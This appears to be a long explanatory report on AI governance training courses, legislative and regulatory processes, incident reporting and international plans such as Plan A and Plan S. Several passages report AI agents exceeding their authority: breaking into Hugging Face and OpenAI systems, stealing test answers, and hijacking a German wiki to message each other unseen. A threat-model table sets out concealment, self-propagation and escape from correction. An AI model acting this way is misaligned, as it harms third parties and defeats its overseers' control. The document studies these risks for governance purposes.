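Faster AI research would leave less time to respond to any of these threats. In Unit 4 of its governance course, BlueDot Impact asks participants what would happen to their preferred strategies if AI substantially accelerated research. It tells them to find where limits on people and computing power still slow research, to ask how OpenAI chose the tasks it measured, and to consider whether safety research would speed up as much as capabilities research.

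The readings start with the argument that AI could sharply accelerate technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort could grow 25-fold, because each year about 2.5 times as many chips are available to run models and each chip does about ten times as much useful work. If AI matched human research effort at the start of a year, their combined effort would be about 13 times as large by the end. They expect this to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human decision-making stays slow. If the 13-day Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, leaders would have had about 31 hours to resolve it.

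*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They broadly agreed that an explosion in AI progress was possible and worth preparing for. The report warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

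The unit also assigns OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the company's internal use of agents up to August. OpenAI published newer figures in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

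The success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast. But the 46% covers only tasks that researchers gave to agents, and they may have picked ones that suited agents, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does.

Even an accurate share would not translate directly into speed. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly, the other 54% would take as long as before, so research would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. In general, the speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of work that agents take over and s is how many times faster they do it. If agents did 90% of the work ten times faster, research would go about 5.3 times as fast, and people would spend just over half of the time it still took on the last 10%. OpenAI makes the same point about the tasks that are hardest to automate, and adds that computing power, which laboratories need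 to test their ideas, also limits progress.

The formula treats p as fixed, but better agents raise it. If p reached 1, only chips and the length of experiments would limit research. The two camps at the workshop disagree largely over whether some of the work will continue to need humans. In OpenAI's data up to August, high-level planning was a tiny fraction of what agents produced. This fits either view, since agents may not have progressed that far yet.

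Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to challenge popular forecasts of the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time. BlueDot and MIT both assign a video summary of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement. The original version of the scenario put this length at 111 times what Naam derives from OpenAI's data. This gap gives participants reason to distrust the scenario's dates, at least for messy real work, but it is weaker evidence about whether the events could happen in that order.

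Safety research may not keep up with capabilities research, because an agent can immediately check whether a change raises a benchmark score but can't so easily check whether the change makes a model more honest. OpenAI says it cannot assume safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

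Two further readings question what governance should aim at. Michael Nielsen argues that the danger comes from the power that deep scientific understanding gives anyone who has it, so keeping AI under control would not remove the danger. Richard Ngo contrasts centralised agents, which are more efficient, with distributed ones, which are more robust. BlueDot applies this contrast to governance, arguing that fear of an explosion tempts people to centralise authority, which makes abuse of power easier.

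### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the premise of a sudden break. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, when organisations, laws and habits change. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes can kill people. MIT's 24 readings on threat models do not include their essay, the most developed alternative to the models above.

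In the threat model of "AI as Normal Technology", the main actors are companies, governments and ordinary wrongdoers who use AI in ways that worsen existing problems such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press. Harm follows when institutions are too weak to respond. Most of the opportunities to prevent it lie outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, while a spam filter or a bank has more information. The paper therefore favors resilience over restricting who may have advanced AI, and argues that restriction would leave society dependent on a few providers.

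"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes capability from power in its discussion of loss of control. It argues that a system becomes dangerous only if people give it power, and that people rarely hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable on smaller ones. It regards catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks it discusses.

This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and power stations, but weaker inside an AI company, where the people who build the tools can adopt them the same day. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The July incident also poses a problem for the argument, because agents obtained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security measures ended the incident and that OpenAI then tightened its controls.

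### One threat model from start to finish

A participant can combine these materials into a model of how automated research could lead to loss of control. The actor is a group of AI agents inside a company, and the route is the company's own research. The main condition is competition, which discourages the company from slowing down to check the agents' work.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 | Status | What could stop it |
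|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company gives much of its AI research to agents | OpenAI's agents do more hours of work than its researchers, with rising success rates | Well supported for partial automation | Limits on which research agents may do |
| 2. People stop checking most of that work | OpenAI missed the July attack for days | Partly supported | Monitoring, and reports to outsiders |
| 3. Agents act beyond their authority | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Observed | Secure test environments |
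| 4. Agents hold a lasting aim that conflicts with people's, and hide it | Models can often tell a test from real use, which would make hiding easier | Mostly conjecture | Tests of a model's aims and honesty |
| 5. They build that aim into their successors | None | Conjecture | Independent checks on each new model |
| 6. They gain enough power that people cannot correct them | None; in July people shut them out | Conjecture | Shutdown plans, and limits on access to money and computers |

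A July 2026 letter adds some support for the first step. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies warned in the letter that their industry was close to fully automating AI research. Toner and colleagues treat the fifth step as hypothetical. In that step, misaligned agents under less oversight might turn the research process towards their own goals.

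There is much less evidence for the steps after the third. An agent can exceed its authority because it pursues its assigned task too hard, with no further aim, and better training and security might fix that. A participant who cites the July incident as proof of the whole chain has skipped the fourth step. If a sceptic points to the missing evidence for the sixth step, they should say what evidence could appear while there was still time to act.

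Joe Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022), which MIT recommends, assigns probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to the six claims in a similar chain, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The inputs are personal judgments, and the product covers only one route to disaster, but participants can use the method to see how much each disagreement matters. For example, the fourth claim is that some misaligned systems would seek power in harmful ways. Someone who raised its probability from 65% to 90% because of the July incident, and changed nothing else, would move the total from about 5% to about 7%.

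## How laws and regulations are made

Several of the safeguards in that last threat model, such as reports to outsiders and independent checks on each new model, would probably need to be required by law, because a company in a race has reasons to skip them. Placement fellowships teach how such laws are made. In the first week of its 2026 orientation, TechCongress held sessions on the structure of Congress, which committees handle which issues, and how a bill becomes a law. In the second week, two former fellows discussed legislation they had worked on, one on algorithmic accountability and the other on national data privacy.

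According to Binghamton University, Horizon's 2027 training covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. Horizon's call for 2026 also listed policy debates on AI and biosecurity. Fellows heading for Congress, the executive branch and think tanks all take the same course, which limits how much it can teach about the procedures of any one.

### From an idea to an act of Congress

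A bill starts in the office of a member of Congress, since only members can introduce one. Suppose the member wants AI companies to report serious incidents. A fellow in the office finds out what the law already requires, talks to companies and researchers, and asks the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research body, for background. Congress's drafting lawyers turn the idea into legal text, and the office looks for cosponsors, preferably from both parties. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, fellows report to a senior staffer such as a legislative director, so they supply material for other people's decisions.

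A real bill of this kind appeared on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, risk assessments and incident reports from frontier developers, with duties that vary by developer size. Its sponsors had begun work before the disclosure. In early June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft AI law that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had worked on with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Members who have text ready when an incident makes the news can act much faster than those who start drafting that day.

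The House then refers the bill to the committees responsible for its subject. No committee is dedicated to AI, so a bill on chip exports goes to Foreign Affairs, one on consumer protection to Energy and Commerce, and one on technical standards to Science. The wording can therefore affect which chair decides whether the bill advances, and a fellow should check which committees would receive it before the text is final.

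Committees hold hearings to gather information. TechCongress treats planning a hearing as one of the most essential parts of its orientation, and its account of a fellow's working day shows why. The fellow writes the hearing memo, researches the witnesses' backgrounds, drafts questions for the member and explains how the hearing fits the office's wider agenda. At a markup, committee members debate the bill's text, vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill on. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI models to the bill at markup. A fellow would help draft such an amendment and find out who might vote for it.

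A bill that clears committee is not guaranteed a vote by the full House. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the floor. Most contested bills first need a "rule" from the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. An open rule lets members offer any relevant amendment, a structured rule allows only those the committee has approved, and a closed rule allows none. TechCongress gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, for which Democratic leaders allowed votes on only two amendments. A fellow whose member wants to change a bill is therefore better off getting the change in at markup.

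In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text, which becomes law if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. All of this has to happen within a two-year Congress. The present one ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses. TechCongress fellows spend about a year on Capitol Hill, so a bill can fail even if a fellow does good work on it from start to finish.

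A new law may come with no money, because Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and funds it each year in another, through different committees. For an incident-reporting law, the appropriation determines whether there are competent staff to read the reports. The fellow prepares the member's funding request, makes the case for it to appropriations staff, and may have to do the same the following year.

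### Agency rules and the courts

Statutes leave a lot of detail to agencies. If Congress told the Commerce Department to collect reports of serious AI incidents, the department would still have to decide what counts as serious, what a report must contain and how soon it is due. It would publish a proposed rule with its reasons, take public comments, often for 30 or 60 days, answer the significant ones and publish a final rule. The White House reviews major rules before the agency publishes them. The process often takes more than a year, by which time developers may well have replaced the models the department had in mind when it drafted the rule.

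A comment that merely calls a rule burdensome achieves little, but if it shows with evidence that a 24-hour deadline would pull engineers away from containing a breach, the agency has to respond, and a court can check whether it did. A congressional fellow may draft a member's comment letter or questions for a committee's oversight hearing on the agency. A Horizon fellow placed in the agency might sort the comments and draft the replies.

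Companies can then challenge the rule in court by arguing that the agency skipped a required step, that its reasoning was arbitrary, or that the statute never gave it the power to make the rule. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 Chevron decision, judges who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Court overruled Chevron in June 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's reading persuasive.

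The wording of an AI bill affects how much freedom an agency has to interpret it. Suppose a statute covers "serious safety incidents" and the agency decides that a near miss counts. Before 2024, a court that found the phrase ambiguous would have accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable. Courts now decide for themselves whether the reading is correct. Congress can still leave the choice to the agency by saying so in the text, for example by covering incidents "as the Secretary defines by rule". A court would then mainly check that the agency had stayed within its limits and explained its decision. Even then, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political importance.

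Defenders of Loper Bright say that interpreting statutes is a judge's job. Critics answer that the meaning of a technical term often depends on facts the agency knows better, and they have a point about AI, since nobody has settled what "loss of control" means. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want legislatures to give agencies narrow but explicit power to revise the reporting rules, because the incidents worth reporting will change as people understand them better. A congressional fellow can influence this directly by getting a sentence that grants this power into the bill.

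### Brussels and London

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposes nearly all EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each work out their amendments. Negotiators from all three institutions then try to agree on one text in private meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both approve the text. Approval in the Council usually requires at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

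The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's draft regulated AI mainly by its use, in hiring or policing for example, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added them later, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made them urgent. Those rules include the duties that now matter most for frontier AI, which is a good reason to teach the legislative procedure as well as the original proposal.

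A code of practice fills in the detail of the EU AI Act. According to the EU AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent chairs drafted it with hundreds of participants and three rounds of feedback. This process gave outside experts a chance to influence detailed rules after the legislators had finished. Companies don't have to sign the code, but the Act's *Article 55* gives them a strong reason to. Developers of the most capable models can rely on an approved code to show that they comply, while those that don't must demonstrate another adequate way of complying.

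Training for Good planned about 60 hours of reading and boot camp for its European tech policy fellows, with 60% on AI governance, 20% on EU policymaking and 20% on cybersecurity. The 12 hours on EU policymaking were meant to cover the institutions, writing policy proposals, competition law, the law-making process with the AI Act as a case study, and the "Brussels effect", by which EU rules change how companies behave elsewhere. Split equally among these five topics, that would leave under two and a half hours for the law-making process. Fellows could follow the AI Act from proposal to adoption in that time, but would hardly have enough time to practise amending it.

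The Talos Fellowship, its successor, gives procedure less prominence. For spring 2026, the Talos Network planned an eight-week online course, a week in Brussels and, for many fellows, a paid placement of four to six months. Seven of the online weeks have listed themes:

- advanced AI and its risks
- approaches to regulation in the EU, the US and China
- Europe's other digital laws
- infrastructure and industrial strategy
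- geopolitics and national security
- international bodies and other influential groups
- AI in the economy

None of the Talos Fellowship's subjects is about how the EU makes a law, though fellows write a policy brief, and speakers at the Brussels summit discuss policy design and implementation. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams recalls weekly reading and debate on much the same subjects.

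The omission matters less than it might seem because Talos places fellows mostly in think tanks, where they can ask a colleague how a trilogue works. The Centre for Future Generations hosts several fellows, and its *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) explains that Talos funds the posts. Someone who goes straight to work for a member of the European Parliament needs to understand trilogues from the first day.

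Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. BlueDot's course assigns a paper by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, on what the country can do internationally through its AI Security Institute without new legislation. Ministers can set up a unit inside a department, fund it and hire researchers without a statute, which is how the government created the institute in 2023. The institute tests models with the developers' agreement, and it can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. It also publishes its research and works with governments abroad, and Arnold and Llerena describe it as a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers too.

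### Authority and the ability to use it

The second unit of BlueDot Impact's governance course is about the difference between having the legal authority to act and having the people, access and technical skill to do so. BlueDot expects participants to find that most institutions have only one of the two. The readings take 2 hours 50 minutes and cover opportunities for federal legislation through 2027, companies' own conditions for halting development, and China's use of standards and evaluations in place of a statute. Participants then do an exercise called "Map it out", in which they work out which institutions exist, how much power each has, how they depend on one another, and where somebody could build what is missing.

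The events of 2026 supply plenty of material for such a map. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, posted on it about 18,000 times in two months and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered this, while OpenAI's monitoring and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, both missed it. A participant might start with something like this:

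| Institution | Legal authority | People, access and skill |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and, since August 2026, fine developers | Missed the wiki takeover; relies heavily on what companies tell it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cannot compel a developer | Has expert staff; tests models that developers agree to share |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports under state law | Specialises in disasters rather than AI models |
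| US executive branch | Can restrict exports | Has large agencies, but export law was not written for this job |
| METR | None | Has expert staff; sees what developers let it see |

The American example shows how broadly a government can apply an old power. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Its senior editor Alan Rozenshtein called the system a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. A participant who had looked only for AI laws would have concluded that the government lacked this power.

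The distinction is useful because each kind of gap needs a different remedy. The AI Office mostly needs technical staff and better access, which means budgets and hiring. The British institute would need a statute to compel anyone. BlueDot's optional reading includes an IAPS paper on bringing technical experts into government quickly in a crisis, when security clearances and contracts can delay their arrival. The right-hand column is harder to fill in than the middle one because a newcomer can look up a statute but may have little more than reputation to judge whether an agency's staff could investigate a model.

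### Who must be told about an incident?

The BlueDot Impact unit now opens with Arnold and Llerena on the Hugging Face attack, and participants ask who, if anyone, had to be told about it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. An earlier version of the unit's reading list did not include a similar case.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates every four weeks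 and a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI noticed the attack on 19 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 24 July. A public statement on 21 July does not count as a report to the AI Office.

Lawyers disagree about whether the reporting duty applied to the attack. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the duty probably does not cover the attack, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 concerns models already on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagrees about this attack but warns that the duty may not cover future incidents.

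The Act's text gives some support to both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before release, which supports Küsters. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which supports the other side because Hugging Face's servers were real. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape badly. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and lawyers would have to consider separately whether and when that model reached the market. For the unreleased model, Küsters seems to have the stronger argument. That result is perverse because developers run their most dangerous tests before release.

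A separate gap concerns misbehaviour that does no measurable harm, such as the wiki takeover. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code sets no deadline for reporting such events. OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, though the Commission would not say when. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not report another incident, known as RubyGems, and the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems under Article 73 but not the duty in Article 55.

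The AI Office can also request information without waiting for a report, but only about incidents it already knows of. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews story, the Office sent requests to both companies about incidents that summer after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Since August, the Office has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

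Goryachev writes that no federal rule in the United States requires an AI company to report an attack by its own agents, and that a planned federal cyber-reporting rule is for operators of critical infrastructure. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on reporting "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

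Arnold and Llerena work through that definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The remaining category applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents did break out and steal the answers to their test, but they may simply have used every available means without hiding anything.
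- This happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. The test was for hacking skill and did not invite an attack on a real company, so the condition is arguably met.
- The episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was small and a long way from mass deaths.

They conclude that it is unclear whether any of these laws covered the attack. Even if one did, a company could comply by reporting little more than a date and a short summary. Hugging Face, as the victim, had different duties. State breach laws would require it to notify people if the attackers had taken certain personal data. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it reported the attack to law enforcement.

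Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on what the government would learn, whether or not anyone was hurt. Companies would report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, including in models they have not released. During an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), objects that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information and leave everyone knowing less. Keeping reports confidential would help with that. So would following the Commission's reporting template, under which filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But voluntary disclosure has a poor record so far.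 OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### What the programmes leave out

TechCongress and Horizon train fellows for Washington because they place them there, but the only American AI laws that might have applied to the Hugging Face attack came from state legislatures. The draft that Roll Call reported in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. A congressional fellow asked to assess a provision overriding state laws has to know what those laws require, who enforces them and what would be lost without them. BlueDot's participants, who read Arnold and Llerena, may be better prepared to do that than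 someone who has spent three weeks studying Congress.

Budgets get little attention too. TechCongress's account of its orientation lists sessions on committees, bills, memos, letters and hearings, but none on appropriations. TFG's outline has no heading for the EU budget, and the closest Talos theme is industrial strategy. Fellows can learn the budget cycle on the job, but seminar participants who don't know it can easily propose a new agency without considering who would pay its engineers.

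The fellowship for congressional staff at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy is entirely about implementation, the work of making a law function once it has passed. The six-week pilot concentrates on what legislators can do to improve implementation. Emily Tavoulareas, a founder of the U.S. Digital Service, designed and leads the program. The government set up that service in 2014, after the Affordable Care Act's insurance website failed at its launch in 2013 even though Congress had passed the law and the agency had the authority to carry it out.

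Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy teaches through case studies and admits staff who develop policy, draft legislation or oversee programmes. They already know how a bill becomes law, so the six-week course can focus on what happens after it passes. If the case were an incident-reporting bill, they would ask who receives a report at two in the morning, whether that person can read an agent's logs, what system stores trade secrets safely, and how long the agency would take to hire someone who can do the job. A drafter can address several of these problems in the bill by granting special hiring powers, setting a start date that leaves time to build the system, or requiring a trial run before the duty takes effect. Georgetown planned to open applications for its spring 2027 cohort in late 2026.

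## Comparing governance proposals and writing about them

Besides narrow proposals such as an incident-reporting law, seminars assign much larger plans for how governments and companies should handle the whole period in which AI catches up with people and overtakes them. Nobody can run a trial of such a plan, so participants have to work out what it depends on, judge how likely those conditions are, and explain their judgment in a page or two for a reader with less time.

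### Nine visions on two axes

Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, an optional reading in the third unit of BlueDot's governance course, argues that a strategy should specify the outcome it aims for. A theory of victory describes an end state in which existential risk is negligible and a plausible way to reach it, so a call for "responsible innovation" doesn't qualify because it includes neither.

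The unit's main map of end states comes from IAPS. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, describes nine "strategic visions", broad views of how the world could get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. BlueDot Impact introduces the map as having two axes: whether governments or private companies are in control, and whether AI development is centralised or distributed. A single state-run laboratory would be governmental and centralised, while competing companies that answer to private inspectors would be private and distributed. A moratorium is harder to place because there would be no development to centralise or distribute. The axes also leave out relations between states, which Delaney and colleagues treat as a further dimension. For example, a state laboratory could try to keep America ahead of China, or it could be one side of a deliberate balance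 between the two countries.

Delaney and colleagues rate each vision on feasibility and on the risks of takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. Green means low risk or high feasibility, yellow is intermediate, and red means high risk or low feasibility. They describe the ratings as subjective, so participants learn more from disputing a single rating than from counting the greens. A vision rated green on every risk may never happen if its feasibility is red, and an easily achieved vision could be the worst of the nine if it is red for takeover.

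The map is most useful for finding policies that don't depend on which vision is best. Better cybersecurity at AI companies helps under almost every vision, since a stolen model can upset any plan for who should have it. Extending America's lead over China is much less useful under a vision that relies on a balance of power.

Given this uncertainty, Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to act before anyone knows whether they will need it. They assume a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, and think that by the time its risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. BlueDot points out that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend much the same policies, even though they expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies. It asks participants where the two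 pairs actually disagree. One likely answer is when to stop preparing and start restricting, which a government has to know for that capacity to be of much use.

### What a proposal takes for granted

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, go down to the level of a single proposal. (Mina Narayanan, the lead author, works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, and is not the Princeton computer scientist.) They break a proposal into why govern, what to govern, who governs and how. Then they look for the assumptions that connect the parts, using three questions:

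- Which risks matter most, and who should have primary oversight?
- Who receives tasks, and can they carry them out?
- Would the proposed tools achieve the stated aims?

California's SB-1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, shows how the method works. Its "why" was to reduce the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, while promoting innovation. The "what" was mainly the development and use of models above a threshold of computing power. The "who" included developers, outside auditors, operators of computing clusters, a state agency and the attorney general. For the "how", the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, follow a written safety protocol and hire an auditor, and it allowed the attorney general to sue them.

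Each link between these parts can fail. The bill depended on there being enough competent auditors with the access they needed, and on the agency being able to keep the definition of a covered model up to date from 2027. It also relied on computing power as a guide to danger, although a small model specialised in biology could be dangerous too.

Narayanan and colleagues applied the questions to five American proposals, from OpenAI, civil society groups, a group of scholars, California and four US senators. Four of the five depend on a government with enough technical talent for jobs such as setting standards, and four depend on a working auditing industry. If either assumption is false, most of the proposals need an extra step to train or recruit people. Hiring is therefore a safer recommendation than any one of the five, which helps explain why seminar participants so often make it. OpenAI's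 2023 proposal also relied on the company's Superalignment team to align superintelligence, and OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

The CSET brief acknowledges that the method leaves out when to govern, because proposals rarely discuss the order of their steps. This is a large gap, and for plans meant to work during an intelligence explosion, timing may matter more than anything else.

### Plan S against Plan A

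BlueDot Impact's *Face off* has participants assume that international coordination is possible and choose between two plans. Plan S is a moratorium on frontier development, while Plan A allows progress to continue only under verified safety conditions. Participants have 50 minutes for the reading. For each plan, they trace the route to a good outcome, then identify the dependency that would be hardest to meet and the failure that would have the most serious consequences.

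The names Plan A and Plan S come from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's new proposal, *AI 2040*, in July. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The team presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. It also wrote the version of Plan S that participants read, so BlueDot adds a summary of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does want a halt.

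#### Plan A

Under Plan A, the two governments first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and each government sends inspectors to the other's factories. The governments also trace existing chips through sales records and the high electricity use of large data centres. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, gives the team's estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners then move the chips to licensed sites, where monitoring equipment shows each side what the other is running.

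From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts, keep them in heavily guarded data centres, and use them for alignment research. AIs from different companies and countries monitor one another for signs of trouble. The countries move on to superintelligence only once the alignment research has succeeded, and the pause can last indefinitely until then.

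The team behind Plan A thinks that waiting at today's level of AI would also be dangerous, because agreements decay, chips improve, and somebody may be cheating with the 1.5% of chips that are unaccounted for. A cheat with all of those chips would have about one sixty-sixth of everyone else's computing power, and the team estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. However, Plan A also requires companies to publish their research methods, which a secret project could copy. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's leader, accepts that such a project would probably steal much of its progress, and therefore wants open projects to limit their own speed.

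Sustaining political commitment may be harder than verifying compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could check AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The work would include fitting special-purpose hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the hardware might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Politically, the United States would have to keep the agreement through at least two presidential elections, and it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, less than three years after agreeing to it. Regulators would also have to decide repeatedly whether the next step up was safe, while companies with idle chips pressed them to approve it.

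In the worst failure, a misaligned system passes its safety tests, both governments raise the ceiling, and millions of copies of the system start doing the research meant to make their successors safe. It would be nearly as bad if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo says the world might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so the race would resume faster than before. To guard against this, Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new chips, either through remote switches or by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Investors seem unlikely to welcome either arrangement.

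The team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe. The case for the plan therefore depends on the alternatives being worse.

#### Plan S

Under MIRI's version of a halt, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. During the halt, researchers would work on alignment and governments would build institutions. Development would resume when it no longer carried the same risks.

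Plan S's rule is much simpler than Plan A's, because inspectors look for forbidden training runs and don't have to judge how safe the permitted ones are. Plan S depends most on patience, since each year without a disaster makes a successful halt look less necessary. Supporters can point to human cloning, which governments have blocked for decades, though cloning never offered the prospect of a trillion-dollar industry or a stronger army.

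The worst failure, and Kokotajlo's main objection, is that the halt could end suddenly when alignment has hardly advanced. Something like this happened about twice in his team's role-plays, when the players capped computing power without opening up research. Few people could work with the AIs, safety research made little progress, and after a few years a new administration lifted the limits. People who already worry about this failure designed the role-plays, so the games show how it could unfold but not how likely it is. A halt that also stopped chip production would reduce the harm from a sudden end, since new data centres take years to build.

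BlueDot gives participants four further points of comparison:

| | Plan S | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Inspectors look for any large training run | Inspectors also check that permitted work stays below the ceiling |
| Institutional competence | Modest during the halt, high when restarting | High throughout, because each rise in the ceiling is a new safety decision |
| Concentration of power | Nobody gains superhuman AI, but whoever controls the restart has great influence | Several companies in several countries reach the same level, but two governments set it |
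| Restarting or speeding up | Needs broad agreement that the danger has passed | Both countries raise the ceiling together once safety evidence satisfies them |

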